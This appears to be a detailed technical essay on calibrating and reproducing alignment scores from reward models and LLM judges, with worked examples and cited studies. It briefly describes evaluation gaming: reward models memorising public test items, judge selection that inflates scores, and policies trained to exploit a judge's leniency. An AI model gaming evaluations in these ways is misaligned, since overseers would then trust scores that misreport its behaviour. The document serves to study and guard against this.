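Independent methods are also harder to find than in chemistry. Weighing and spectrometry tend to fail for different reasons, but two judge models may share training data, and crowd workers may use a language model without disclosing it. When independent methods disagree, they may be measuring different quantities. In that case, the certifier should issue two references instead of averaging them.

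### When a reference becomes public

Unlike a standard weight, which works just as well when everyone knows its mass, a set of test items becomes less reliable as a reference once it is public. Developers may include the items in training data without noticing, and a reward model can then reproduce the reference labels without being able to judge similar responses. If it has memorised 300 of 1,000 pairs and gets 75% of the others right, its accuracy on the set is 82.5%. Developers can also make scores misleading without training on the set, by trying many versions of a judge and keeping the one that scores best. Planted-fault models have a similar problem, because published transcripts of their tests could help later models recognise such tests.

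One remedy is to sequester the data, as NIST does in one of its programmes. An independent body keeps the items secret, runs the developer's model on them and returns only the result. This makes the reference harder to check, because developers can't search the items for errors like the empty responses in HH-RLHF, and outsiders can't repeat the evaluation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. The items are also hard to keep secret, since each returned score reveals a little about them, and a model that runs on its provider's servers exposes every prompt to the provider.

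As a compromise, the body could publish each set of items after replacing it. Each year, it could prepare a new set and have the same annotators label the old and new sets together, so that it could link their values and state the uncertainty of the link. It could then release the old set for inspection, and the old set's certificate would expire on the day of release.

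## Calibrating a reward model or judge against human labels

A reference set affects an alignment score only if the reward model or judge producing the score is calibrated against it. Calibration means running the model or judge on responses that people have already labelled and using the results to correct its scores on new responses. The correction assumes the labels are correct, so any errors in them carry over into the corrected scores.

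### Correcting a pass/fail judge

A judge that passes or fails each response can make two kinds of mistake, which push the pass rate in opposite directions. Its sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes, where "good" means that people would pass them. Its specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. The observed pass rate combines the good responses it rightly passes with the bad ones it wrongly passes:

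observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

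Suppose a judge passes 80% of a policy's responses. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70, the true share of good responses is 0.50/0.60, or 83%. In 1,000 responses, the judge passes 750 of the 833 good ones and 50 of the 167 bad ones, which makes 800. If its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60, the true share is 0.40/0.55, or 73%. An 80% pass rate is therefore consistent with true shares about ten points apart, and a reader can't tell which is correct without knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

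The first judge overstates a policy's pass rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%. At exactly 75%, its two kinds of mistake cancel out. It also shrinks differences between policies, so two whose true rates are 10 points apart will differ by only 6 points in its verdicts. The correction restores the full difference but also magnifies any error in the observed rate. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad responses equally often, and no correction can help.

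Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. If the first judge passes only 25% of a policy's responses, the corrected rate is −8%. Lee and colleagues' code replaces negative values with zero, but a developer should look at the original value first. It could be the result of chance in a small sample, or of a change in the judge's error rates.

Lee and colleagues tested the method by simulating the first judge with 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's mistakes nearly cancel.

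They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate the win rates of six older chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Here a "pass" means people prefer the chatbot's response to its opponent's. They calibrated the judge on 10% of the human-labelled pairs and tested it on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

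The correction can improve a ranking or make it worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never ranked the six chatbots in the same order as people's votes, while the corrected ones did so in 37% of random splits of the data. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the correction reduced the share of splits with the right ranking from 86% to 46%, because the noise from the small calibration set outweighed the bias that the correction removed. When the calibration set was four times as large, the corrected ranking was right more often than the raw one (75% against 61%).

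### Which responses to label, and whether to use a judge at all

A developer with a fixed budget can improve the correction by labelling good and bad responses in the right proportion. When a policy's pass rate is high, most of the doubt comes from the sensitivity, so good responses deserve more of the labels. Lee and colleagues' rule for a fairly accurate judge is

bad / good = (1 / observed rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

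With an observed rate of 80% and the first judge's error rates, the ratio of bad to good responses in the labeled sample should be 0.25 × √3, or about 0.43. A budget of 200 labels should then cover about 140 good responses and 60 bad ones. The developer begins with a pilot of perhaps ten of each to get rough error rates.

Nobody knows which responses are bad until people have labelled them. If the developer instead selects mostly responses that the judge has failed for labelling, the estimated sensitivity will be too low, because the good responses in that sample are disproportionately those that the judge got wrong. The developer would have to weight the sample to correct this bias.

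Instead of using human labels to calibrate a judge, people could label the new policy's responses directly. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses with the same number of labels, assuming that the judge can score unlimited responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, it gives the more precise estimate only when both exceed about 0.85, even at a true rate of 50%, which favours the judge most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close and newer models may succeed. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

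That comparison counts all the labels toward a single result. If a developer reuses one calibration for ten policies, each result accounts for only a tenth of the labels, so the case for using a judge depends largely on whether its calibration remains valid from one policy to the next.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average score directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In its basic form,

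estimate = judge's average on all responses + average of (human label − judge's score) on the labelled responses

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 responses. People label a random 200 of them and pass 83%, while the judge passes 79% of the same 200. The judge is 4 points too strict on the labelled responses, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 84%. The method also works for continuous scores and for any kind of judge error, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample of those being scored.

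How much a judge reduces the uncertainty left by human labels depends on its sensitivity and specificity. If a policy's true pass rate is 83%, human labels on 200 responses give a standard uncertainty of 2.6 points on their own. Adding a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 barely changes this, but a judge with 0.95 for both would reduce it to 1.6 points.

The two corrections behave differently when the labelled responses come from a different source than the responses being scored. Suppose the first judge passes 60% of a policy's responses when the true rate is 50%. If 75% of the responses in the calibration set are good, the judge's mistakes cancel there, so prediction-powered inference makes no adjustment and gives 60%. If only 25% are good, it subtracts 20 points and gives 40%. The sensitivity-specificity correction gives 50% in both cases. Lee and colleagues found this pattern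 in simulations and concluded that their estimator remains unbiased under distribution shift.

This claim covers only one kind of shift, a change in the proportion of good responses. It assumes that the judge passes good responses at the same rate in both sets, and that the pass rate for bad responses is also the same in both. The simulations made the same assumption, so they could not test it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, which requires enough labels in each group.

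### Calibrating continuous scores

For a reward model, the simplest correction multiplies the gap between two scores by a constant k before applying σ. If people prefer the higher-scoring response in only 60% of pairs with a gap of 1, as in the earlier example, k is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The correction can reverse a decision. The new policy whose rewards changed by +7, −1, −1 and −1 on four prompts had an expected win rate of 45%. The corrected win probabilities are 94%, 40%, 40% and 40%, which average 54%, so the developer would release the new policy. However, the 94% is an extrapolation if the labelled pairs had only small reward gaps.

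A judge that grades responses from 1 to 5 needs a calibration curve that maps its grades to human grades. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares two ways to fit one. A Bayesian linear corrector estimates an intercept and a slope, and the uncertainty of each. A neural transport method trains a small neural network to move each judge score gradually to its corrected value, so the relation can be nonlinear. Morandi fitted both to "anchors", which are responses with both a judge score and a reference score, and tested them on 200 other responses.

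With 100 anchors, the linear corrector came out as 1.10 + 0.86 × the judge's score, so it turned a 3 into 3.68. The results on the test responses were:

| Method | Anchors | Average error per response | Mismatch in the spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Neural | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

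Morandi recommends the linear corrector for about 100 anchors and the neural method for 1,000 or more. The case for the linear corrector at 100 anchors is weak. The linear corrector was better only at matching the spread of scores, and that result comes from a single run. Over 50 runs with different random draws, its average mismatch was 0.060, no better than the neural method's single result. Its practical advantages are that it is simple, fast and easy to inspect.

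The neural method's advantage at 1,500 anchors comes partly from the experiment's design. The experiment used a simulated judge whose scores had a curved distortion that no straight line can fit, and its reference scores came from GPT-4, not people. It therefore shows how the two methods handle a known distortion, but real judges may distort scores differently.

Every corrected version had a mean within 0.08 points of the reference. A corrector that ignored the judge and returned the calibration set's average for every response would also pass this test, as Morandi points out, even though it would give every future policy the same score.

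Both methods share a milder form of this fault, because they predict the reference score from the judge's score. When the judge is noisy, these predictions are pulled toward the calibration set's average. For a roughly linear judge, the corrected mean recovers only a fraction r² of a policy's true difference from that average, where r is the correlation between judge and reference scores. In Morandi's test r was about 0.90, so a policy that is truly half a point better would appear only 0.4 points better. To avoid this, the developer can model how the judge's score depends on the reference score and then invert the relation, as the sensitivity-specificity correction does for pass-fail scores.

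*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 calibration methods on five datasets that people had rated from 1 to 5. Fourteen improved significantly on the raw judge scores. Quantile matching performed best overall. It replaces a judge's score with the human score at the same position in the distribution. For example, if the judge gives 60% of responses a 3 or less and people give 60% a 4 or less, a 3 from the judge becomes a 4. Quantile matching reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points.

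Calibration barely changed how well the judges ranked responses, and their median rank correlation with people was 0.49. Calibration corrects the scale of the scores, but a judge that ranked worse responses above better ones will still do so. Methods fitted once to all the available labels had only 4.3% less error than when fitted to a tenth of them.

### Calibrating a panel of judges

Developers who combine several judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel, have to calibrate the panel as a whole. The most flexible method is a table that lists, for each pattern of verdicts, the share of people who preferred response A. Seven judges who can each answer A, B or tie produce 3⁷ = 2,187 patterns, so a few hundred labels leave most of the table empty. A simpler method is to give each judge a weight and calibrate the weighted total.

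*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared the simple methods with the table on four benchmarks, using a pool of seven judges. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of those the difference was too large to attribute to chance. On LLMBar, a benchmark for following instructions, the mean squared error with 300 labels was 0.186 for the simple methods and 0.203 for the table. The table was useful in simulated data where the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts. There, its error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 once the labels covered all the verdict patterns.

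Whether to drop weak judges is less clear. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* for keeping them, because calibration can use a judge that is predictably wrong. If a judge picks the better response only 30% of the time, reversing its verdicts makes it right 70% of the time. The argument is sound if the developer knows each judge's reliability, but the experiments give it little support. On one benchmark, recalibrating a majority vote raised its accuracy from 70% to 100%. That suggests nearly all the labels had the same value, so a calibrator could score perfectly without using the verdicts.

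### When a calibration stops applying

A calibration holds only for the conditions under which the developer made it. For a judge, these include the model version, the prompt template, the rubric, the language and the range of responses.

When Zhu and colleagues made small changes to the wording of the prompt for four judges on LLMBar, about a third of the individual verdicts changed. Sensitivity and specificity measured with the old prompt would be poor estimates of their values with the new one.

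Each rubric also needs its own calibration. In the comparison by Subasic and colleagues, the dataset mattered more than the method, the judge or the number of labels. The hardest dataset was BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric. No method got its error as low there as most methods did on the other four datasets. A single correction has to average over all the rubrics, though the judge may apply some too strictly and others too leniently.

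All five datasets were in English. A developer who wants to score responses in Swahili would need labels from Swahili speakers, because a judge may make different mistakes in the two languages.

The difficulty of the items also matters. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, small models that read a judge's internal activations, to estimate the probability that its verdict is right. They tested the probes on two benchmarks not used in training. For a judge based on Qwen 32B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on JudgeBench was 6 points with the probe and 11 when the judge stated its own confidence. On the easier RewardBench, the gap was 11 points with the probe and 3 with the judge's stated confidence. The probe gave cautious estimates, which suited the hard items but were too low for the easy ones.

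A developer should recalibrate whenever one of these conditions changes, or when the raters' standards do. It is harder to know when to recalibrate a judge accessed through a provider's API, because the provider may update the model without changing its name. Subasic and colleagues had no control over GPT-5's weights, so they ran their experiments one after another and averaged the results. This limits the problem within a study, but the model may still have changed by the time someone uses the calibration six months later.

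Developers can detect changes in a judge by running it on a check set of labelled responses before each use. Suppose a judge used to pass 30 of the 100 bad responses in the check set and now passes 40. Its specificity has dropped from 0.70 to 0.60, and the old correction would give an estimate of 86% for a policy whose true rate of good responses is 83%. The developer can usually recalibrate by running the updated judge on the original labelled set, without paying for new labels.

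Another option is a judge with downloadable weights, which stay the same for as long as the developer keeps the file. The loss in accuracy may be small. Subasic and colleagues found that calibration removed 84% of the difference in error between GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b, a much smaller open model.

### Right on average, wrong for one policy

A judge's error rates may differ between policies even if the judge has not changed. Suppose a developer calibrates the first judge on equal numbers of responses from policies C and D. Both policies have a true pass rate of 70%, but C's bad responses are confident and well formatted, while D's are clumsy. The judge passes half of C's bad responses and only a tenth of D's.

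| | Policy C | Policy D | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Observed pass rate | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| Corrected with the pooled rates | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The correction is exact for the two policies combined but off by 10 points for each one separately. It also widens the false gap between them from 12 points to 20, because it enlarges every difference, including those caused by the judge's mistakes. More labels from the same mixture would not fix these errors and would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

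This could easily happen in practice. Morandi lists self-preference among the known biases of judge models, so a judge may score responses from its own model family more leniently. The problem is even more likely with a policy trained to maximize the judge's score. Lee and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment does not settle how common the problem is, because they calibrated the judge separately for each chatbot, on pairs that included that chatbot's own responses.

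A developer can test for it by having people label a random sample of the new policy's responses. Among 100 responses from policy C, about 30 would be bad, and the judge would pass about 15 of them instead of the expected 9. That difference is enough to raise suspicion, but the sample is too small to measure the new specificity well. The developer can also use the labels for prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need error rates from other policies. But labeling a few hundred responses from every new policy removes much of the saving that justified the judge, and if the judge is mediocre, those labels alone would give an almost equally precise estimate.

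## How much scores vary when the work is repeated

Outsiders can rely on a score, corrected or not, only if repeating the measurement gives roughly the same number. How close the numbers should be depends on what changes between attempts. They should be much closer when the same judge scores the same responses again than when someone retrains the reward model or another team produces the score from a published description.

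### Same conditions and changed conditions

The usual terms come from *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that laboratories know as ISO 5725-1. Under repeatability conditions, one operator measures identical items with the same method and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the method and items stay the same but the laboratory, operator and equipment change. If only some factors change, ISO calls the conditions intermediate. Results vary least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

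The standard's 1994 edition lists five factors that can make results vary. Each has a rough counterpart for alignment scores:

| Factor | Weighing flour | Scoring a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The cook | The human raters, and the team that writes the prompts and the code |
| Equipment | The scale | The reward model or judge, and the hardware it runs on |
| Calibration | The weight used to check the scale | The labelled responses used to correct the scores |
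| Environment | Temperature and damp | Software versions, and other users' requests on the same server |
| Time | Wear between weighings | Updates to the model between runs |

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Changing the seed a judge uses to sample its words adds scatter to the readings of one instrument, while training a reward model with a different seed produces a different instrument.

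ISO describes a result as the sum of a general mean m, a bias B specific to each laboratory, and an error e that changes with every measurement. The variance under reproducibility conditions is the variance of B plus the variance of e. Suppose a laboratory's win rate for one policy has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across reruns of its judge, and the biases have a standard deviation of 3 points across laboratories. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(0.8² + 3²), or about 3.1 points.

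The standard converts these spreads into limits that the difference between two results should stay within 95% of the time. For normally distributed results, the limit is about 2.8 standard deviations, which gives 2.2 points within one laboratory and 8.6 points between laboratories. If one laboratory gets 65% and then 61% for the same policy, something has probably changed, but the same difference between two laboratories is within the limit. A developer who has only rerun its own judge knows the 2.2-point limit but can't calculate the between-laboratory limit from it.

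ISO's definitions apply only to results on a continuous scale. Mean rewards and win rates are close enough to continuous, but single verdicts of "A" or "B" aren't, so for those researchers usually report an agreement coefficient or how often the verdicts change. Good repeatability alone is weak evidence that scores are accurate, because a frozen reward model gives the same input nearly the same score every time, whether or not that score is right.

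### Training the same reward model again

Banerjee and colleagues trained ten identically configured reward models on about 50,000 preference pairs, then had each model score both responses in every RewardBench pair on a scale from 1 to 20. For each pair, they calculated the variance across the ten models of the chosen response's score, and of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores.

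| Category | Score variance, median | Score variance, mean | Gap variance, median | Gap variance, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 4.22 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 4.95 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 5.56 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, or about a tenth of the scale. Much of this variation is harmless because it only shifts each prompt's arbitrary zero point, and that shift cancels in the gap between two responses' scores on the same prompt.

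The table allows a rough estimate of how much error cancels in the gap between two scores. If each model's errors on the two responses were unrelated and equally large, the gap's variance would be twice the score's, or 8.4 for chat. The gap's actual mean variance is 2.37, so about 72% of the score variance in chat is common to both responses. The same calculation gives 99% for reasoning. The offset does not cancel in a mean reward published by itself.

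The gap variance remaining in chat is 2.37, which is a standard deviation of about 1.5. Suppose the scores are in logits and the ten models' average gap is 1. A gap of 1 corresponds to a prediction that 73% of people prefer the chosen response. A model one standard deviation below the average would predict 38%, and a model one standard deviation above it would predict 92%. The tiny variance for reasoning may mean that the ten models agreed about which answer was right, but it could also mean that they all gave both answers nearly the same score.

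The ten models were also less independent than the phrase "independently trained" suggests. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model. They then froze its language model, added nine output layers to the original one, and trained only these ten layers further, each with 2,048 weights. The ten models therefore share every internal feature of the language model and differ only in how they weight those features. Scores from ten models trained separately from start to finish would probably differ more.

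The design may also overstate the spread in the gaps. The ten layers trained together for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may be left over from their random starting weights and might have shrunk with more training. The variances are a good warning that scores can vary, but a poor estimate of how much they would vary if a laboratory trained the whole model again. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses an overlapping set of ten models, so it isn't independent confirmation.

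An older experiment, reported in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), retrained whole models from scratch. At each of three sizes, it pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest had 3 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but few teams could afford to repeat the design with large models.

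The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on a dataset of helpfulness preferences averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. This happened at every model size, for both helpfulness and summaries.

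Reward models that pick different favourites from the same 16 responses may not disagree much about quality, since several responses may be about equally good, and random picks would differ 94% of the time. It is more worrying that reward models from other pretraining seeds rated a model's favourite responses significantly lower than models from the same pretraining seed did. Arbitrary offsets are unlikely to explain this, because Eisenstein and colleagues had modified the loss to pull the scores in each pair towards zero. Models from the same pretraining seed therefore tend to share errors, and fine-tuning one base model several times, which takes less compute than repeating the pretraining, misses part of the spread. During RLHF the models' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially if the penalty for drifting from the original policy was weak.

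In ISO's terms, retraining a reward model is an intermediate condition, because the team, method and data stay the same but the instrument is new. Whether the spread in scores between retrained models belongs in a score's uncertainty depends on how the developer has defined the quantity. If the score is the mean reward from one published set of weights, other reward models that the same recipe might have produced are irrelevant. If the developer publishes only the recipe, every outsider has to train a new reward model, and the spread between models belongs in the uncertainty.

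### Asking the same judge again

Judge models can fail the milder test of repeatability. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks one of two chatbots or declares a tie, Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3, which had the highest alpha, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons.

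Part of this variation is deliberate, because the judges sampled their words at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling, but Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it also makes judges less accurate. Their evidence for this loss of accuracy is thin. When Qwen3 checked summaries against the original articles, it scored 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% in single runs with sampling, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across those runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs raised the score slightly, to 80.6%.

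Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a judge on a cloud server fully repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges ten times each with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

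The likely cause is rounding, although Ayyagari offers this as a hypothesis and didn't test it. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. On a busy server, the order can depend on what other requests the machine is handling, and a tiny difference sometimes changes which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In ISO's list this would count as environment, like a draught across a laboratory balance. All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and other providers' systems may behave differently.

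These changes affect a published average less than they seem to. Gemini's verdicts changed mainly on close calls. On the items where its verdict ever changed, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that roughly 12% of the items, or 60 of the 500 prompts, were unstable. Even if each of those 60 verdicts were a coin toss, the win rate's standard deviation between runs would be 0.8 points, while the choice of 500 prompts contributes up to 2.2 points. Gemini's top models were the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs, whatever the cut-off, but for the two Sonnet judges, the models in the top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

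Variation between repeat runs matters most when the differences between policies are small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reran its judge-based metrics ten times on 200 examples per task. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

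Taking a majority vote over repeated trials reduces the scatter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which covers 29 tasks, the vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. Eleven trials cost eleven times as much as one, which reduces the savings from using a judge. The vote also identifies only the judge's most frequent verdict, which may be wrong.

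### Changing the order, the wording or the judge

Repeating the same input cannot reveal an error that the input causes every time. A common one is position bias, where the verdict depends on which response comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured both agreement between reruns and how often the verdict changed when the two responses swapped places. Five of its judges show how little the two have to do with each other:

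| Judge | Agreement between reruns (alpha), MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.946 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B had almost perfect repeatability, yet swapping the order of the responses changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. The 2026 models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little of this order effect. Developers who use weaker judges can treat order as a known bias by running each comparison both ways and averaging the results.

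The agreement figures are also far higher than Haldar and Hockenmaier's on the same benchmark. Differences in settings, such as the sampling temperature, probably account for much of the gap. Better models can't fully explain it, since the small Qwen model scored 0.99 here and a larger Qwen model scored 0.56 in their study. A repeatability figure for a judge therefore means little without the settings used.

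A rerun also keeps the wording of the prompt the same. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges four versions of each grading prompt, all at temperature zero: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They fitted an item response model in which each response has a single hidden quality and each version of the prompt has its own thresholds for awarding each grade.

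The fitted model gives two figures for each judge. The first measures how much the tightness with which same-grade responses cluster in quality varies between prompt versions, as a fraction of its average. Choi and colleagues accepted values up to 0.10, a limit that analytical chemists also use. The second is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than estimation error, for which they required at least 0.70. No judge met both limits on every criterion. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both limits for helpfulness on the HelpSteer2 data.

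More detailed instructions often made scores vary less between versions of a prompt. When GPT-4o graded how natural a chat reply sounded, the variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned step by step. But when Qwen3-235B graded how understandable the replies were, the variation fell from 0.27 to 0.14 with the detailed prompt, then rose to 0.44 with step-by-step reasoning. Each figure is based on only four versions of a prompt, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

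Choi and colleagues changed only surface details of the prompt, because they regard a prompt with a new structure as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. ISO's definitions support this distinction, since even reproducibility conditions keep the method the same. A judge has a precision problem if a typing error changes its grade, but if reordering the rubric changes the grades, the two sets may come from different methods, which need not agree.

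Replacing the judge causes the largest changes. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of all pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, average scores differed by about 2 points between judges. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results based on public leaderboards, model generations and vendors' product tiers, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every rerun of Gemini, but only eight held under every judge that evaluated them.

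These comparisons come close to reproducibility conditions, although one researcher ran everything on one platform. The Arena-Hard figures also depend on a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off some of the longer answers. Four judges are too few to estimate how much judges vary in general. ISO warns that its 95% limits may be considerably off with fewer than 30 laboratories. Using human operators does not guarantee stable scores either, as the repeated collection of the WS353 word ratings showed.

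### Training the policy again

Some scores are meant to describe a training method rather than a single trained policy, such as when a developer reports that a new form of RLHF raises the win rate by 3 points. Testing such a claim requires training several policies, because the result of a single run may be due to chance.

Some of the random variation comes from the reward model. Banerjee and colleagues built a second set of 20 reward models as output layers on a shared base, and used them one at a time to train policies based on Qwen2.5-7B. They scored the policies with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. The probability that a policy scored worse after training than before was 28% with a tight limit on how far training could move it, and 64% with the loosest limit. The 20 reward models were weak, with an average accuracy of only 58.6% on held-out pairs, so better ones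 should carry less risk.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained an unusually large number of policies. For every pairing of a policy with a reward source, it trained 80 with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and 80 with a variant that penalises moves towards responses whose reward is uncertain. The variant's results consistently varied less. This is encouraging, but any method that moved the policy less would also reduce the spread.

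Few teams have the compute for 80 runs of a large model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), which used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards instead of RLHF, has only one seed for most settings because each run took about 64 hours of GPU time. Four runs of Qwen3 8B on programming problems averaged 0.884 on the validation set, with a standard deviation of 0.013 (1.3 points). The reward came from running unit tests. RLHF would add variation from the reward model, so 1.3 points is more likely to be too low than too high as a guess for RLHF on a similar task.

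Much larger swings can occur even without reinforcement learning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and spent several weeks comparing training data and schedules. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had tried to explain.

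The poor run failed to give its final answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect formatting more than reasoning. From the three scores, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points and calculated how many runs a fair comparison needs:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / Δ)²

Here n is the number of seeds each method needs for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% level. Detecting the largest reported effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. This calculation rests on only three runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. Whatever its exact value, a difference of 3 points between two single runs is no evidence that one method is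 better unless somebody has shown that repeated runs of the same method vary by much less than that.

Safety scores vary for similar reasons. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often 150 small models refused harmful requests. They attributed 49% of the variation to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later training.

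### When the method itself is incomplete

Suppose a developer reports a win rate of 65% and an outsider gets 61%. If the developer's own reruns range from 60% to 66%, the problem is repeatability. If the developer always gets 65% and the outsider always gets 61% with the same code and settings, the problem is reproducibility. Often, though, the results differ only because the developer's description left out a setting and the outsider had to guess it. The difference disappears once the developer supplies the setting.

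Repeating RLHF work involves guessing many settings. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang et al., 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, lists more than 20 implementation details. Huang and colleagues used a different family of models, so they could not expect to match the original numbers, but they reproduced the trend that larger models produced better summaries.

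Scores also depend on the point in training at which the developer takes them, a setting that is easy to forget. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the two Llama 3.1 8B runs averaged 0.658 at their best checkpoint but 0.505 at the last one. Both numbers are correct, and the 15-point difference is about six times the standard deviation between the two runs' final scores. If a report gives only one of these numbers without saying which, outsiders cannot tell a failed replication from a different choice of checkpoint.

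A benchmark's name doesn't specify the scoring method either. AlpacaEval 2 has a raw win rate and a length-adjusted one, since judges tend to favour long responses. Ayyagari used the raw version and checked whether this choice affected the 15 expected results. For one of them, a disagreement between judges disappeared under one of two possible length adjustments.

The code that reads the judge's verdict can also change the score. In an early trial, Ayyagari's program could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers because they didn't follow the requested format. Suppose this happens on 24 of 100 prompts and the new policy wins 50 of the other 76. The win rate is 66% if the program drops the unreadable answers, 62% if it counts them as ties and 50% if it counts them as losses. Ayyagari solved the problem by forcing the judges to return a structured verdict. If a developer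 reports only "win rate, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro", readers can't tell which rule the developer applied.

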